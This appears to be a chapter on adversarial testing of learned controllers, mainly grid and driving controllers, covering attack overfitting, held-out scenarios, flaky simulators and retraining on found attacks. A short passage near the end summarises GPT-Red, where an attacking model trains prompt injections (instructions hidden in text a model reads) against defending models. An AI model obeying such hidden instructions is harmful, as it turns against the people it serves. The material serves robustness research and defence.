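Attack overfitting occurs when an attack scores well in the scenarios used by the search but much worse in others. For example, a schedule that disables a battery at second 410 may cause severe harm because a cloud reaches the solar panels at second 415, but do almost nothing under a clear sky. Any search that keeps the highest-scoring attacks produces some overfitting, because part of a high score usually comes from details of the run that will not recur.

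An attack can depend on its original conditions at several levels:

| What changes | Example on the voltage grid | If the attack then stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Same day and demand, different passing clouds | It relied on chance events in one run |
| Scenario more broadly | A winter evening instead of a summer afternoon | It works only in certain conditions |
| Controller version | Same design, trained again | It exploited a quirk of one trained network |
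| Simulator | Different software, or the real grid | It may have exploited an error in the model |

An attack can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, disabling two particular batteries may do harm under every seed and in every season but become harmless once the engineers retrain the controller.

A controller can also overfit, as the SPADES controller probably did when it lost performance on new grids. This is a flaw in the controller itself, whereas overfitting in an attack weakens the evidence against the controller. When a tester moves an attack to a new grid, the attack may lose whatever made it effective on the old one, but the controller also loses the advantage of having trained on the old grid, so the score can move in either direction.

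### Picking the best of many noisy scores

Suppose a tester scores 1,000 equally strong attacks once each, and each score is the attack's true strength plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will overstate that attack's strength by about 3.2 on average.

Averaging reduces the error. With 25 independent scenarios per attack, the noise in each average has a standard deviation of 1/√25 = 0.2, and the winner looks about 0.65 too strong. More generally,

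expected excess = m × σ / √n,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, n is the number of scenarios and m is the average maximum of as many standard normal values as there are attacks. With σ = 1, the excess is:

| Equally strong attacks compared | 1 scenario each | 5 scenarios each | 25 scenarios each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 0.65 |
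| 658,008 (every set of 5 from 40) | 4.8 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of attacks. If a tester could run all 2.1 trillion timed schedules on one scenario each, it would be about 7.2. These figures are too high for most real searches, because two sets that share four of their five actions will have similar errors. Reusing the same scenarios in every round is also a problem, because each new set builds on one that benefited from the same chance details.

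Real attacks differ in strength, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Let τ be the standard deviation of true strength among the attacks, again with a normal distribution. The expected true lead of the winner over the average attack is then its observed lead multiplied by

τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

If τ and σ are both 1, the best of 1,000 attacks, each scored on one scenario, appears to lead by 4.6 but truly leads by 2.3. With 25 scenarios each, it appears to lead by 3.3 and truly leads by 3.2. Averaging finds a stronger attack and scores it more accurately, but it takes 25 times as many rollouts.

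With only 1,000 rollouts in total, a tester in this example finds the strongest attack by using a few scenarios per attack during the search. Scoring 200 attacks in five scenarios each gives a winner with a true lead of 2.5, compared with 2.3 for scoring 1,000 attacks once and 2.1 for scoring 40 attacks in 25 scenarios each. The winner's score in five scenarios would be about 0.5 too high, so the leading attacks need more runs in scenarios that the search has not used.

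### What common seeds leave unsolved

Common seeds make comparisons fairer, but they remove only part of the noise. The score of an attack S in a scenario w has three parts:

F(S, w) = strength of S + effect of w + fit between S and w.

The effect of scenario w, such as a storm raising all the losses, is the same for every attack, so it cancels when the tester compares attacks in the same scenario. The fit between attack S and scenario w differs from attack to attack and therefore remains in the comparison. In the opening example, the fit is the benefit one schedule gets from one cloud.

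Suppose the scenario accounts for 80 per cent of the noise variance and the fit between attack and scenario for 20 per cent. With common seeds, the winner of 1,000 equally strong attacks leads the average attack by about 1.4 standard deviations of the noise instead of 3.2. That lead still depends on those seeds, and rerunning the winner with them in a deterministic simulator will return the same score every time. The scores may also all be too high if the chosen scenario happened to be a storm.

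In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) tested a controller that lands a simulated spacecraft. They fixed the simulator's random seed to make every test repeatable, but this also fixed the landscape, so only the initial push on the craft varied. The failures they found can be reproduced, but they all happened over the same terrain, and a push that causes a crash there might be harmless elsewhere.

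### Replicating a search method

Their main purpose was to check published claims about MDPFuzz, a testing tool that searches for starting conditions that make a learned policy fail. It changes earlier test inputs slightly and keeps the new versions that lower the policy's reward or lead to unfamiliar sequences of states. Its developers had reported in 2022 that searching for unfamiliar sequences, called coverage guidance, helped it find more faults.

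Mazouni and Gotlieb found serious bugs in the original MDPFuzz program. In a navigation task, it was supposed to save each run's starting state for reuse, but it saved a reference to a state that changed during the run. The saved tests therefore started where earlier runs had ended, after the policy had already succeeded or failed. With the bugs fixed, the program ran fewer than half as many tests in the same time. A simpler fuzzer without coverage guidance then found more faults than MDPFuzz in three of the four original tasks, all except a driving task.

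They also rewrote both fuzzers from scratch and compared them with random testing on seven tasks, with 5,000 tests per run. They did five runs per task, or three for driving. The simpler fuzzer always found at least as many faults as MDPFuzz, and it found 175 per cent more in an aircraft collision-avoidance task and 33 per cent more in driving. Both fuzzers beat random testing in six tasks. In the spacecraft task, where only about 0.5 per cent of inputs cause a failure, all three methods performed equally.

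In the driving and navigation tasks, random testing also found more varied failures, spread widely over the input space, while the fuzzers' failures were concentrated in certain clusters. This is only suggestive, because it comes from two-dimensional maps of data with up to 406 dimensions, but it fits the earlier evidence that guided searches tend to find similar failures repeatedly.

The study did not rerun individual failures under new conditions, so it does not measure whether the attacks overfit to their original scenarios. It does show that a fault in the test program can create apparent discoveries and change which search method looks best. A tester can catch some of these faults by replaying each reported attack from a fresh start with separate setup code.

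### Simulators that give different answers

Replaying an attack in a driving simulator often gives a different result, even with the same seed. Engineers call a test flaky if it passes on some runs and fails on others when nothing has changed. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin examined CARLA and MetaDrive, two widely used open-source driving simulators, and found that 43.6 per cent of their benchmark scenarios were flaky. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites work by Osikowicz and colleagues that put the figure for CARLA at about a third, and attributes the problem to causes such as bugs and the rendering engine.

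Other measurements are much lower. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1 to 5 per cent of its test cases were flaky, depending on how the researchers defined a failure. The definition matters because small variations change the verdict only in runs close to the pass mark. A search for failures is likely to produce many such runs, so its results may be flaky more often than ordinary tests.

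The causes are partly outside the tester's control. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and programs that run at the same time. Mazouni and Gotlieb note that vehicles in CARLA choose a random direction at each junction, which the tester cannot control. A grid simulator that only solves equations has fewer sources of variation, so these percentages may not apply to it. The tester can check this by running a few attacks 20 times each with identical settings.

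*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) found that flaky tests, whose results vary between identical runs, were common across two simulators and five test setups and could significantly change the results of automated searches. As an invented example, suppose each of 1,000 attacks has a 10 per cent chance of causing a failure because of simulator noise alone. Running each attack once will produce about 100 failures. Rerunning those 100 will produce about ten, and rerunning the ten will produce about one. A tester who stopped after the first round would report about 100 attacks as harmful, even though they are no worse than the rest.

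Noise also disrupts the step that shrinks an attack to its essential actions. Suppose an attack causes a blackout in 80 per cent of runs, and one of its actions contributes nothing. The tester removes that action and runs the rest once. The chance that no blackout occurs, and the tester wrongly keeps the action, is 20 per cent. Deciding by the majority of three runs lowers this chance to about 10 per cent. Delta debugging, an automated method for shrinking failing inputs, has the same problem because it also compares single outcomes.

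Even a perfectly repeatable simulator can be wrong. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running tests in more than one simulator, because failures on which they agree should be more reliable. Agreement is good evidence if the simulators use different models, but two simulators with the same simplified battery model will share its errors. Failures that appear in only one simulator also need investigation, because discarding them all could remove attacks that depend on a real effect the other simulator leaves out.

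### A protocol with held-out scenarios

A tester can measure attack overfitting by keeping some scenarios out of the search. Two separate groups are better than one, because choosing among the leading attacks is another selection and introduces its own bias:

1. Before the search, divide the scenarios into a search group, a selection group and a final-test group. Decide what score counts as a working attack.
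2. Run the search on the first group only.
3. Shrink the leading attacks to minimal sets, remove duplicates and run those that remain in the selection group.
4. Choose a few attacks from these new scores, then run them once in the final-test group.
5. Report the average score in the search and final-test groups, the drop between them, and the share of final-test scenarios in which each attack works.
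6. Run the same attacks on other controllers and, if possible, in another simulator.

The search could use 20 scenarios, the selection 50 and the final test 200. If 30 attacks reach selection and three reach the final test, the two checks take 30 × 50 + 3 × 200 = 2,100 evaluations. Ten rounds of swap search with 20 scenarios take 35,000, so the checks add 6 per cent. Selection alone would not be enough, because even if all 30 attacks were equally strong, the best of them would still look about 0.3 too strong after 50 scenarios, assuming the noise in each scenario had a standard deviation of 1.

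The groups must differ in the conditions that could affect the attack. Suppose a tester creates 200 scenarios by adding random clouds to ten recorded days, then assigns them to groups at random. The same ten days will appear in all three groups, and an attack that depends on one unusual day will pass the final test. The tester should instead assign each day, or even each season, to a single group. The final-test group also loses its value if the tester changes the search after a disappointing result and tries again, because the test scenarios have then influenced the search.

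An attack may score lower in the final test because the scenarios there are milder, not because it fails to generalize. Comparing it with a baseline, such as random attacks of the same size, helps separate these causes. Suppose the best attack scores 8.0 in the search group and 5.0 in the final test, while random attacks average 3.0 and 2.5. Milder conditions lowered the random average by only 0.5, but the best attack's lead over it fell from 5.0 to 2.5, so half of its apparent advantage did not carry over to the final test.

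An attack's average score does not show how many scenarios it works in. If an attack works in 160 of the 200 final-test scenarios, the estimated share is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 74 to 85. Another attack with the same average score might work in only ten scenarios and do enormous damage in those. Listing the conditions in which each attack works (high demand, low sunshine or a particular battery already in use) would let an operator predict when the grid is exposed.

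To help interpret the test on other controllers, the team can train the same design several times from different random starting points. If an attack works against only one copy out of five, it probably exploits a quirk of that copy. If it works against all five but not against the reference controller, the cause is more likely to be the training method or the design. If it also defeats the reference controller, the weakness may lie in the grid itself. This may partly explain why the adversary that Pan and colleagues trained against one grid controller also harmed two others.

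### Evidence from evolved programs

The published searches for fixed attacks discussed so far do not report how far scores fell on held-out scenarios. The nearest comparison comes from AI-evolved programs like those AIChilles tests. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, evolved programs for 11 computing tasks. In one task, a program must finish a job before a deadline as cheaply as possible. It can rent discounted cloud computers that may become unavailable at any moment, or pay full price for reliable ones. Its score depends on recordings of when the discounted computers were available.

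To study overfitting, Cheng and colleagues put 30 per cent of their data in a training set and 70 per cent in a test set. They ran the search once with all the training data and once with only 3 per cent of it, which covered a single pattern of availability. The programs from the smaller run did worse on workloads outside that pattern. Cheng and colleagues list overfitting as a common failure of such searches and recommend more diverse tests that include edge cases.

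This is only an analogy, because that search changes a program to suit its workloads, while an attack search changes a set of harmful events to suit its scenarios. But the selection step is the same, so a tester who searches on three sunny afternoons can expect attacks suited to sunny afternoons, just as the evolved programs suited one pattern of availability.

Their main result for this task also shows why the recordings used in the search should be kept out of the evaluation. The best program saved on average 7 per cent more than the best published method, but that average covers the full evaluation set, which appears to include the 30 per cent sample of recordings used in the search. If the program saved 10 per cent more on that sample and 5.7 per cent more on the other recordings, the average would still be about 7 per cent. Reporting results for the unseen recordings separately would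 show whether there was such a difference.

### Average, worst case or hardest cases

The choice of fitness function affects how far an attack generalises. The usual choice is the mean score over n scenarios. A tester could instead use the highest score in any scenario, which is the worst case for the system, or the average of the highest scores, such as the top quarter. In finance, this average is called expected shortfall or conditional value at risk.

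These invented attacks, each run in 20 scenarios, show how the three measures differ:

| Attack | Scores in 20 scenarios | Mean | Worst case | Average of hardest five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 in all 20 | **4.0** | 4 | 4.0 |
| Q | 10 in five, 1 in the other 15 | 3.25 | 10 | **10.0** |
| R | 14 in one, 1 in the other 19 | 1.65 | **14** | 3.6 |

P ranks first by mean damage because it is moderately harmful on every day. The mean suits an adversary who cannot choose the day and a tester who wants to know the typical damage. R ranks first by worst case, although that result depends on a single rollout. Q ranks first by the average of the hardest five because it is very harmful under conditions that occur a quarter of the time. If an adversary can read a weather forecast and wait for those conditions, Q is probably the most dangerous of the three.

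The worst case is also the measure most prone to overfitting. Suppose again that 1,000 attacks are equally strong and their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. If the search tests each attack on 20 scenarios and selects by mean score, the selected attack's score will fall by about 0.7 on 20 new scenarios. If it selects by worst case, the score will fall by about 2.2. For the average of the hardest five, the drop is between these two, because that measure uses more than one run but discards most of the data.

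A sensible compromise is to search on the average of the hardest quarter of scenarios and report all three measures from the final test. The tester then needs enough scenarios that the hardest quarter includes several runs. With only four scenarios, it is a single run, and the average is the same as the worst case. Each kind of scenario must also appear about as often in the test as it does in reality. If half of the test days are heatwaves, both the mean and the hardest-quarter average will exaggerate the risk.

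### When one narrow failure is enough

An engineer could object that much of this effort is unnecessary. If a controller is claimed to keep voltages safe after the loss of any five devices, one valid run in which it fails disproves the claim, even if the attack works in no other scenario and the search tried a million attacks to find it. Selection bias affects the estimate of an attack's average strength, but not whether the controller failed in that run.

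This objection is correct for a requirement that must always hold, provided the attack is possible and the failure is repeatable. A narrow failure can also be serious, because an attack that works on 3 per cent of days works on about 11 days a year, and an adversary needs only one. An engineer trying to repair the controller may find a single run that can be replayed step by step more useful than an average over 200 scenarios.

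An attack is repeatable if the same controller fails again under the same attack, scenario and seed. If the simulator gives different results for identical runs, the tester should rerun the attack and report how often the controller fails. Three failures in 20 runs may reveal a weakness in the controller or an error in the simulator, and the record of one failed run isn't enough to tell which.

An attack needs to hold beyond its original scenario when the tester uses it to support a broader claim. To rank attacks, the tester has to compare their strength without the luck that helped the winner. To estimate risk, the tester needs to know how often the harmful conditions occur and how likely an adversary is to carry out the attack. The failure rate during the search gives neither figure, because the search deliberately concentrates on harmful cases. Generality also matters when engineers choose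 attacks as training data, since training on an attack that works only with one cloud pattern may do little to prepare the controller for other days.

### Starting a new search from old attacks

An attack that fails in a new scenario may still be a useful starting point for another search. *Bridging the Gap Between Theory and Practice* (Hou, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark for methods that reuse solutions from earlier tasks. Part of it attacks policies that play three Atari games. Each attack changes four pixels in one frame and succeeds if the policy then prefers a different move. These attacks falsify the policy's observations, unlike the action sets discussed here, but the benchmark shows how much reuse can speed up a search.

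For each target frame, the researchers first ran searches on 1,000 other frames and stored the results. They then measured how many generations a new search needed before its first success. The table gives the results when 24 per cent of the stored frames were closely related to the target:

| Method | BeamRider | Qbert | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from scratch | 61 | 42 | 85 |
| Copying old solutions into the first generation | 33 | 30 | 57 |
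| Best method that learns which old tasks to use (sTrEO) | **8** | **6** | **5** |
| A method that reuses directions of past improvement (DVTrEO) | 74 | 60 | none recorded |

The best method still did well when only 4 per cent of the stored frames were related to the target, needing 13, 17 and 5 generations. But reuse can slow a search, as the last row shows. Copying search directions from unrelated tasks may lead the new search away from good attacks.

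These results do not show that finished attacks carry over unchanged. Even the best method needed at least five generations of ten candidates before its first success. The stored results gave the new search starting points, which it then had to adapt. The evidence is also narrow. Hou and colleagues specified 30 repetitions for each experiment, but each game had only one target frame.

The number of generations also leaves out the work of building the archive. In BeamRider, the best method saved 53 generations, or about 530 evaluations. Each of the 1,000 earlier searches could use up to 1,000 evaluations, so a tester who built the archive for this purpose might need to run about 1,900 new searches to save as many evaluations as the archive took. The best methods also took more computing time than starting from scratch when both ran for the full 1,000 evaluations. Reuse makes more sense if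 the archive already exists, as it would for a team that tests every new version of the same controller.

The tester could start one search from each of the ten action sets that worked best against the previous version, and ten more from random action sets. The random starts reduce the risk of finding only variations of old attacks. DreamTest's genetic algorithm had a similar problem when it kept replaying logged crashes. Before the search modifies an old attack, the tester should run it unchanged in the final-test scenarios to see whether it works on the new version.

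## Does training on found attacks help, and what does an empty search show?

Once a search has found attacks that hold up in new scenarios, engineers can add them to the controller's training. Siemens proposed this at the end of the SPADES project. A full cycle has five steps:

1. Search for strong attacks on the current controller.
2. Mix those attacks into the training runs, alongside ordinary ones.
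3. Retrain the controller.
4. Run the new version under the old attacks and without any attack.
5. Freeze the new version and search again from the beginning.

Stopping at step 4 can make a poor repair look good, because the controller may have learned to handle only the attacks it trained on. On the voltage grid, it might learn to use a spare battery whenever devices d and e fail together, but still lose control when d fails with e's neighbour. Relying on the spare battery can also create a new weakness, since an adversary can now disable it too. And the controller may do worse on ordinary days because it prepares for attacks that rarely come. Step 4 measures that loss, but finding a new weakness requires a new search. The second search should have the same menu, budget and number of rollouts as the first, since otherwise damage may drop only because there was less searching.

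### Early experiments with controllers

Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*, trained lunar-lander controllers while an adversary tampered with their engine commands. The attack, from the 2019 study by Lee and colleagues, pushes each command towards actions that the controller would rarely choose, on the assumption that rare choices are bad ones. One version concentrates the change in a single engine command, and the other spreads it over both. The controllers trained for 15,000 runs with an attack at every step. The table gives average rewards:

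| Controller | No attack | Concentrated attack | Spread attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.21 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Trained under the concentrated attack | 2.21 | 2.39 | not reported |
| Trained under the spread attack | 1.74 | not reported | 2.00 |

Above 2.5, the craft landed and shut off its engines. Between 1.0 and 2.5 it landed but left them running, and below 1.0 it crashed or flew away. Training on the attack eliminated the damage it caused, but in the spread case it also reduced the ordinary reward by about a fifth.

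Both retrained controllers scored higher under attack than without it, which Tan and colleagues call counterintuitive. The controllers had never trained without a disturbance and may have come to rely on it. The researchers recomputed the attack from each retrained network, but they used the same method, which no longer produced a harmful attack. A different method, such as the adversary that plans its budget several steps ahead, might have found a harmful one.

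*Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* describes the fixed opponent that Omnes and colleagues built for a 2020 competition on controlling transmission grids. Once a day, at a random time, the opponent disconnected one of ten lines for four hours, favouring lines carrying more than their usual load. Omnes and colleagues then tested three controllers from that competition and one from an earlier competition that had no opponent. A score of 0 is what a controller that does nothing would get, and a score of 80 means the controller completed the scenario.

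| Controller | Competition had an opponent | Score without opponent | Score with opponent | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agnet | yes | 71 | 61 | 10 |
| binbinchen | yes | 64 | 52 | 12 |
| lujixiang | yes | 74 | 45 | 29 |
| zenghsh3 | no | 58 | 19 | 39 |

The pattern suggests that training against the opponent helped, but Omnes and colleagues warn that they had only one strong controller from the earlier competition. The four controllers also came from different teams, so their designs may explain part of the difference.

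In a second test, without an opponent, the researchers simulated the loss of each of the ten lines at every step and checked for overloads before the controller could respond. Their measure gave 95 per cent of the weight to the worst fifth of the lines. The rl_agnet controller did best in almost every scenario, but the other two from its competition did little better than a baseline that only reconnects lines. Those two had probably learned to recover from an outage but not to prepare for one. When Pan and colleagues later retrained a single controller against different opponents, training against one that favours loaded lines helped much less than training against a learned adversary.

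### One adversary or several

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) use a walking robot to explain the problem with a single adversary. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot can learn to lean north. It may then fall when the wind comes from the south or when there is no wind. They instead train several adversaries together with the controller and draw one at random for each run. Each adversary adds a push to the robot's commands, limited to a quarter of the controller's own range.

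To check for overfitting, they tested controllers against adversaries from other training runs. A controller trained with one adversary did well against that adversary and very badly against the others. Controllers trained with three did about equally well against all of them. The researchers also ran the controllers on robots with altered friction in individual body parts, which none of the training had included. These are the average rewards:

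| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Random friction and mass in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | **1,636** |
| Half Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | **6,406** | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | **3,613** |

Training against three adversaries instead of one helped the hopper a lot, the cheetah modestly and the ant hardly at all. Varying friction and mass at random worked best for two of the robots but badly for the cheetah, whose controller became good at low friction and poor elsewhere. Anyone testing a power-grid controller should therefore compare any trained adversary with random outages, which take less computation.

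The swap test is also weaker than a fresh search, because the unfamiliar adversaries had trained against other controllers and so had not searched for this controller's particular weaknesses.

Some researchers avoid training an adversary. *ARMOR* (2025) trains a drone controller on information about attacks on its sensors, and matches the performance of an adversarial method with far fewer training steps. The controller copes with single types of attack that it has not met before, but generalises less well to attacks on several sensors at once. Grid outages could cause the same difficulty, since the worst ones often cause harm in combination.

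### Nine rounds of Go

The most thorough test of the loop used Go programs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports adversaries that beat KataGo in more than 97 per cent of games, even when KataGo looked far enough ahead to be stronger than any human. Training them took less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. In the best-known attack, called cyclic, the adversary leads the program to form a ring of stones whose safety it misjudges, then captures the ring. Amateurs can easily learn to avoid this mistake.

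Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was the cyclic positions that KataGo's developer had already added to its training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds of the loop, retraining the program against each new adversary and then training the next adversary against the retrained program. For the third, they built a program with a different type of neural network, in case the original type caused the weakness. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The second column below gives the amount of look-ahead, counted in simulated continuations per move. For KataGo, 64 is enough for superhuman play.

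| Defence | Continuations per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions in training (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Cyclic positions in training (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of the loop | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of the loop | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

Step 4 alone would have made both programs look robust. The version whose training included cyclic positions never lost to the original adversary, and the program from the ninth round usually beat all the adversaries it had trained against. Yet the adversary that won 81 per cent of games against the ninth-round program was trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train that program.

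Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, differing in its size or the pattern of stones inside it. A human would defend against all of them in the same way, so KataGo had apparently learned particular shapes rather than the general principle. One attack of a different kind led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, after which a rule against repeating positions stopped it from recapturing. This weakness may have come from retraining or existed before it.

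The loop gave some protection. The adversary with the 81 per cent win rate won only 4 per cent of games when the program examined 4,096 continuations per move. Tseng and colleagues think a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might eventually remove the remaining vulnerability, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

A grid adversary with five actions out of 40 has far fewer options than a Go player who moves every turn, so the loop could run out of new attacks much sooner on a grid. The Go results are still a good reason to check this with a new search.

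### Fresh attacks in later studies

Later studies in other fields have found the same pattern. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that simple retraining against fixed adversaries gave poor protection. A more elaborate defence worked better, but it failed when the attackers retrained with a different number of hostile agents.

Ikeda (2025), in *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning*, attacked a neural network that reads eight measurement bits from a quantum computer and predicts whether an error has occurred. The adversary flips bits to cause a false alarm. It succeeded 91.2 per cent of the time at first, usually with a single flip, and 16.2 per cent after the network was retrained. A new adversary then found a different bit to flip. Ikeda does not give its success rate, so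 the overall improvement from retraining is unknown.

Retraining also lowered the network's ordinary accuracy from about 96 to 94.5 per cent. Always answering "no error" would score 92 per cent, so retraining removed more than a third of the network's advantage over a constant answer. With eight bits there are only 256 possible inputs, so a tester could have checked them all without a learned adversary.

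A defence can still help against attacks found by a new search. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026) compares defences for robots that act on camera images. The attack places computed patches in the images, and the researchers recomputed the patches against each defended robot, with the same limit of 50,000 steps. On one group of tasks, the better defence raised the success rate from 61.4 to 81.2 per cent, about the same gain as against the old patches. On longer tasks, it raised the rate from 28.6 to 46.6 per cent, so the robot still failed more than half the time.

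There is also encouraging evidence from language models. In *GPT-Red* (2026), an attacking model and several defending models train against each other. The attacks are prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that the defending model reads. Resistance to them rose almost steadily on held-out tests, although these tests are less demanding than a new search against the finished model. An attacker trained against one fixed model found attacks that worked mainly on that model, which agrees with Vinitsky and colleagues' finding that variety in training matters.

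In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that attackers can target the defence itself. For eight rounds, AI coding agents wrote attack programs and a defence program for the Autoware driving system. In round 2, the attacks stopped the car from finishing in any of the five matches. The defence then added a recovery program that drove the car directly, and in round 3 the car reached its goal every time. But the recovery program switched itself off whenever another program sent commands on the same channel. In round 4 an attacker sent commands on that channel, and the car crashed.

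The same researchers also tested a walking robot. Without a defence, 30 of 40 attacks stopped it from finishing a three-metre walk. With a defence, it finished in only 11 of 90 runs under those attacks. The coding agents rewrote software rather than retraining a policy, and each system went through only one series of eight rounds. The study therefore illustrates how a repair can create a new weakness, but does not measure how often retraining a controller does so.

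### How strong should the training attacks be?

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* that controllers should not be trained only against the strongest attack available. Such a controller may do badly under weaker attacks or none. Real attackers often have to get past protected equipment, and even researchers find it hard to compute the strongest attack.

They train a small set of different policies instead. After each run, the program becomes more likely to use policies that have earned high rewards, so it gradually settles on the one that suits the current attacker. They tested a set of five on four simulated robots under attacks that falsify observations. On the walker, the set's average reward was 6,319 without an attack and 5,803 under the strongest one, compared with 4,156 and 2,722 for a leading earlier method. On the ant, the figures were 5,769 and 4,312,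 compared with 5,596 and 3,164. The earlier method did better under one learned attack on the cheetah, scoring 5,365 to the set's 5,089. Less caution can't fully explain the set's gains, because it also did better under the strongest attack on all four robots. The ability to switch policies probably helped too.

Switching takes time, however. If a run has H steps with a reward of at most 1 each, the set contains K policies and the attacker has appeared in T runs, Liu and colleagues prove that the expected average shortfall is at most

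2H × √(K ln K / T) + δ.

The shortfall compares the program with the best single policy for those runs, and δ is how far the set may fall short of that policy. With five policies and 800 runs, the first term is 0.2H, a fifth of the highest possible reward. In the experiments, the program found its best policy within 800 runs. That is acceptable for a simulated robot, but a grid operator cannot go through hundreds of days of attacks to learn which policy works. Training also took about twice as long as with the earlier methods.

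Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the strength of each attack instead. Their example is a robot that must cross a narrow bridge. In open ground it can recover from a strong disturbance, but the same disturbance on the bridge makes the task impossible, and the robot learns nothing from it. They therefore require every training attack to leave

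best reward under attack ≥ W + α × (N − W),

where N is the best achievable reward without an attack, W is the best achievable under the worst attack, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If N is 100, W is 20 and α is 0.3, a good enough controller must still be able to earn 44. Schott and colleagues report that middling values of α produced controllers that withstood a wide range of attack strengths and kept their ordinary performance. In deep learning they have to estimate these rewards, so the guarantee is only approximate.

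This rule is similar to searching on the reference gap. A tester who has already run a reference controller under every found attack can use those results to choose the training attacks.

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, train a controller to withstand the worst small changes to its commands without using a separate adversary. The controller learns two estimates of future reward: the usual one, and one that assumes the most harmful permitted change at every later step. Designers set a weight that determines how much each estimate counts, so they must explicitly trade ordinary performance against robustness. The method suits continuous commands better than a list of possible outages.

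### When the search finds nothing

If a new search finds no strong attack, the controller may be sound or the search may be weak. The nine rounds of training in Go include some weak searches. In rounds 5, 6 and 8, the new adversary won relatively few games against the program it had trained to beat. Anyone who stopped after one of those rounds could have concluded that the training had worked. But the adversary from round 9 beat all of those programs, and Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during their own training.

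Random testing gives a firmer answer to a narrower question. Suppose a fraction p of all scenarios leads to failure. The probability that n independent random scenarios all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 300, this equals 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099.

If 300 scenarios all pass, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. If n scenarios all pass, the upper limit is about 3/n. Showing that failures occur in fewer than one in a million scenarios would take about three million passes with no failures, or 35 days at one second each.

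The bound applies only to the distribution the scenarios came from. If all 300 are ordinary summer days, it does not cover winter or any attack. If each also includes a random set of five disabled devices out of 40, the bound still allows about 6,500 of the 658,008 possible sets to cause a failure, and an adversary needs only one. Random sets also tend to miss failures that require several particular devices to be disabled together. Only 666 sets include a given three devices, so 300 random sets have a 74 per cent chance of including none of those 666.

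An adaptive search gives no such bound, however many rollouts it uses. One round of swap search takes 3,500 rollouts, but 3/3,500, or less than 0.1 per cent, would be meaningless as a bound because all 175 neighbours share four of their five devices with the starting set, the search picks later sets based on earlier results, and none of the sets comes from the distribution of normal use. The tester can report which sets the search tried and how much damage the worst one did. To get a bound as well, the tester can set aside 300 random runs before the search starts and report them separately.

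### Planting weaknesses to test the search

A tester can check how good a search is by running it on a controller that is known to have a weakness. One way to add a weakness is to wrap the controller in a small program that freezes its outputs when certain devices fail together. A colleague chooses the devices and keeps them secret, and the tester runs the search as usual. Older versions of the controller with known faults also work, and their weaknesses are more realistic.

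Suppose the colleague plants 20 weaknesses, one at a time, and the search finds 14. Its estimated detection rate is 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 46 to 88. Suppose also that engineers think there is an even chance that the real controller has a weakness of this kind. After an empty search, the probability that it has one is

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5) = 0.23.

With a detection rate of 95 per cent, the probability would fall to about 5 per cent. An empty result is much harder to interpret if the search has never passed such a test.

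The result depends on which weaknesses the colleague plants. If every planted weakness involves two devices that also do some damage alone, even greedy selection will find most of them, and the high detection rate won't apply to three devices that do harm only together. The planted weaknesses should therefore involve different numbers of devices, and some should do no damage until the last device fails. The detection rate also applies only to the number of rollouts used in the trial, so the real search needs at least as many.

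### From a search to a failure rate

Importance sampling can use what a search has learned to estimate how often failures occur, one of the aims in the survey by Corso and colleagues. The tester draws scenarios from a new distribution q that makes failures more common, then gives each failure a weight that corrects for the change. If p(x) is the probability of scenario x in normal use, the estimated failure rate from n runs is

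(1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the runs that failed.

Suppose a storm disables each of 40 devices independently with probability 0.01, and the controller fails whenever devices d and e are both out. The true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000 storms. A search has already found this pair, so the tester raises the failure probability of d and e to 0.5 each and keeps the other devices at 0.01. About a quarter of the simulated storms then cause a failure, and each failure has a weight of (0.01/0.5)² = 0.0004. The estimate is 0.25 × 0.0004 = 0.0001, the true rate. With 400 runs, its standard error is about 9 per cent of the true rate. Ordinary random testing would need about 1.3 million runs for the same precision.

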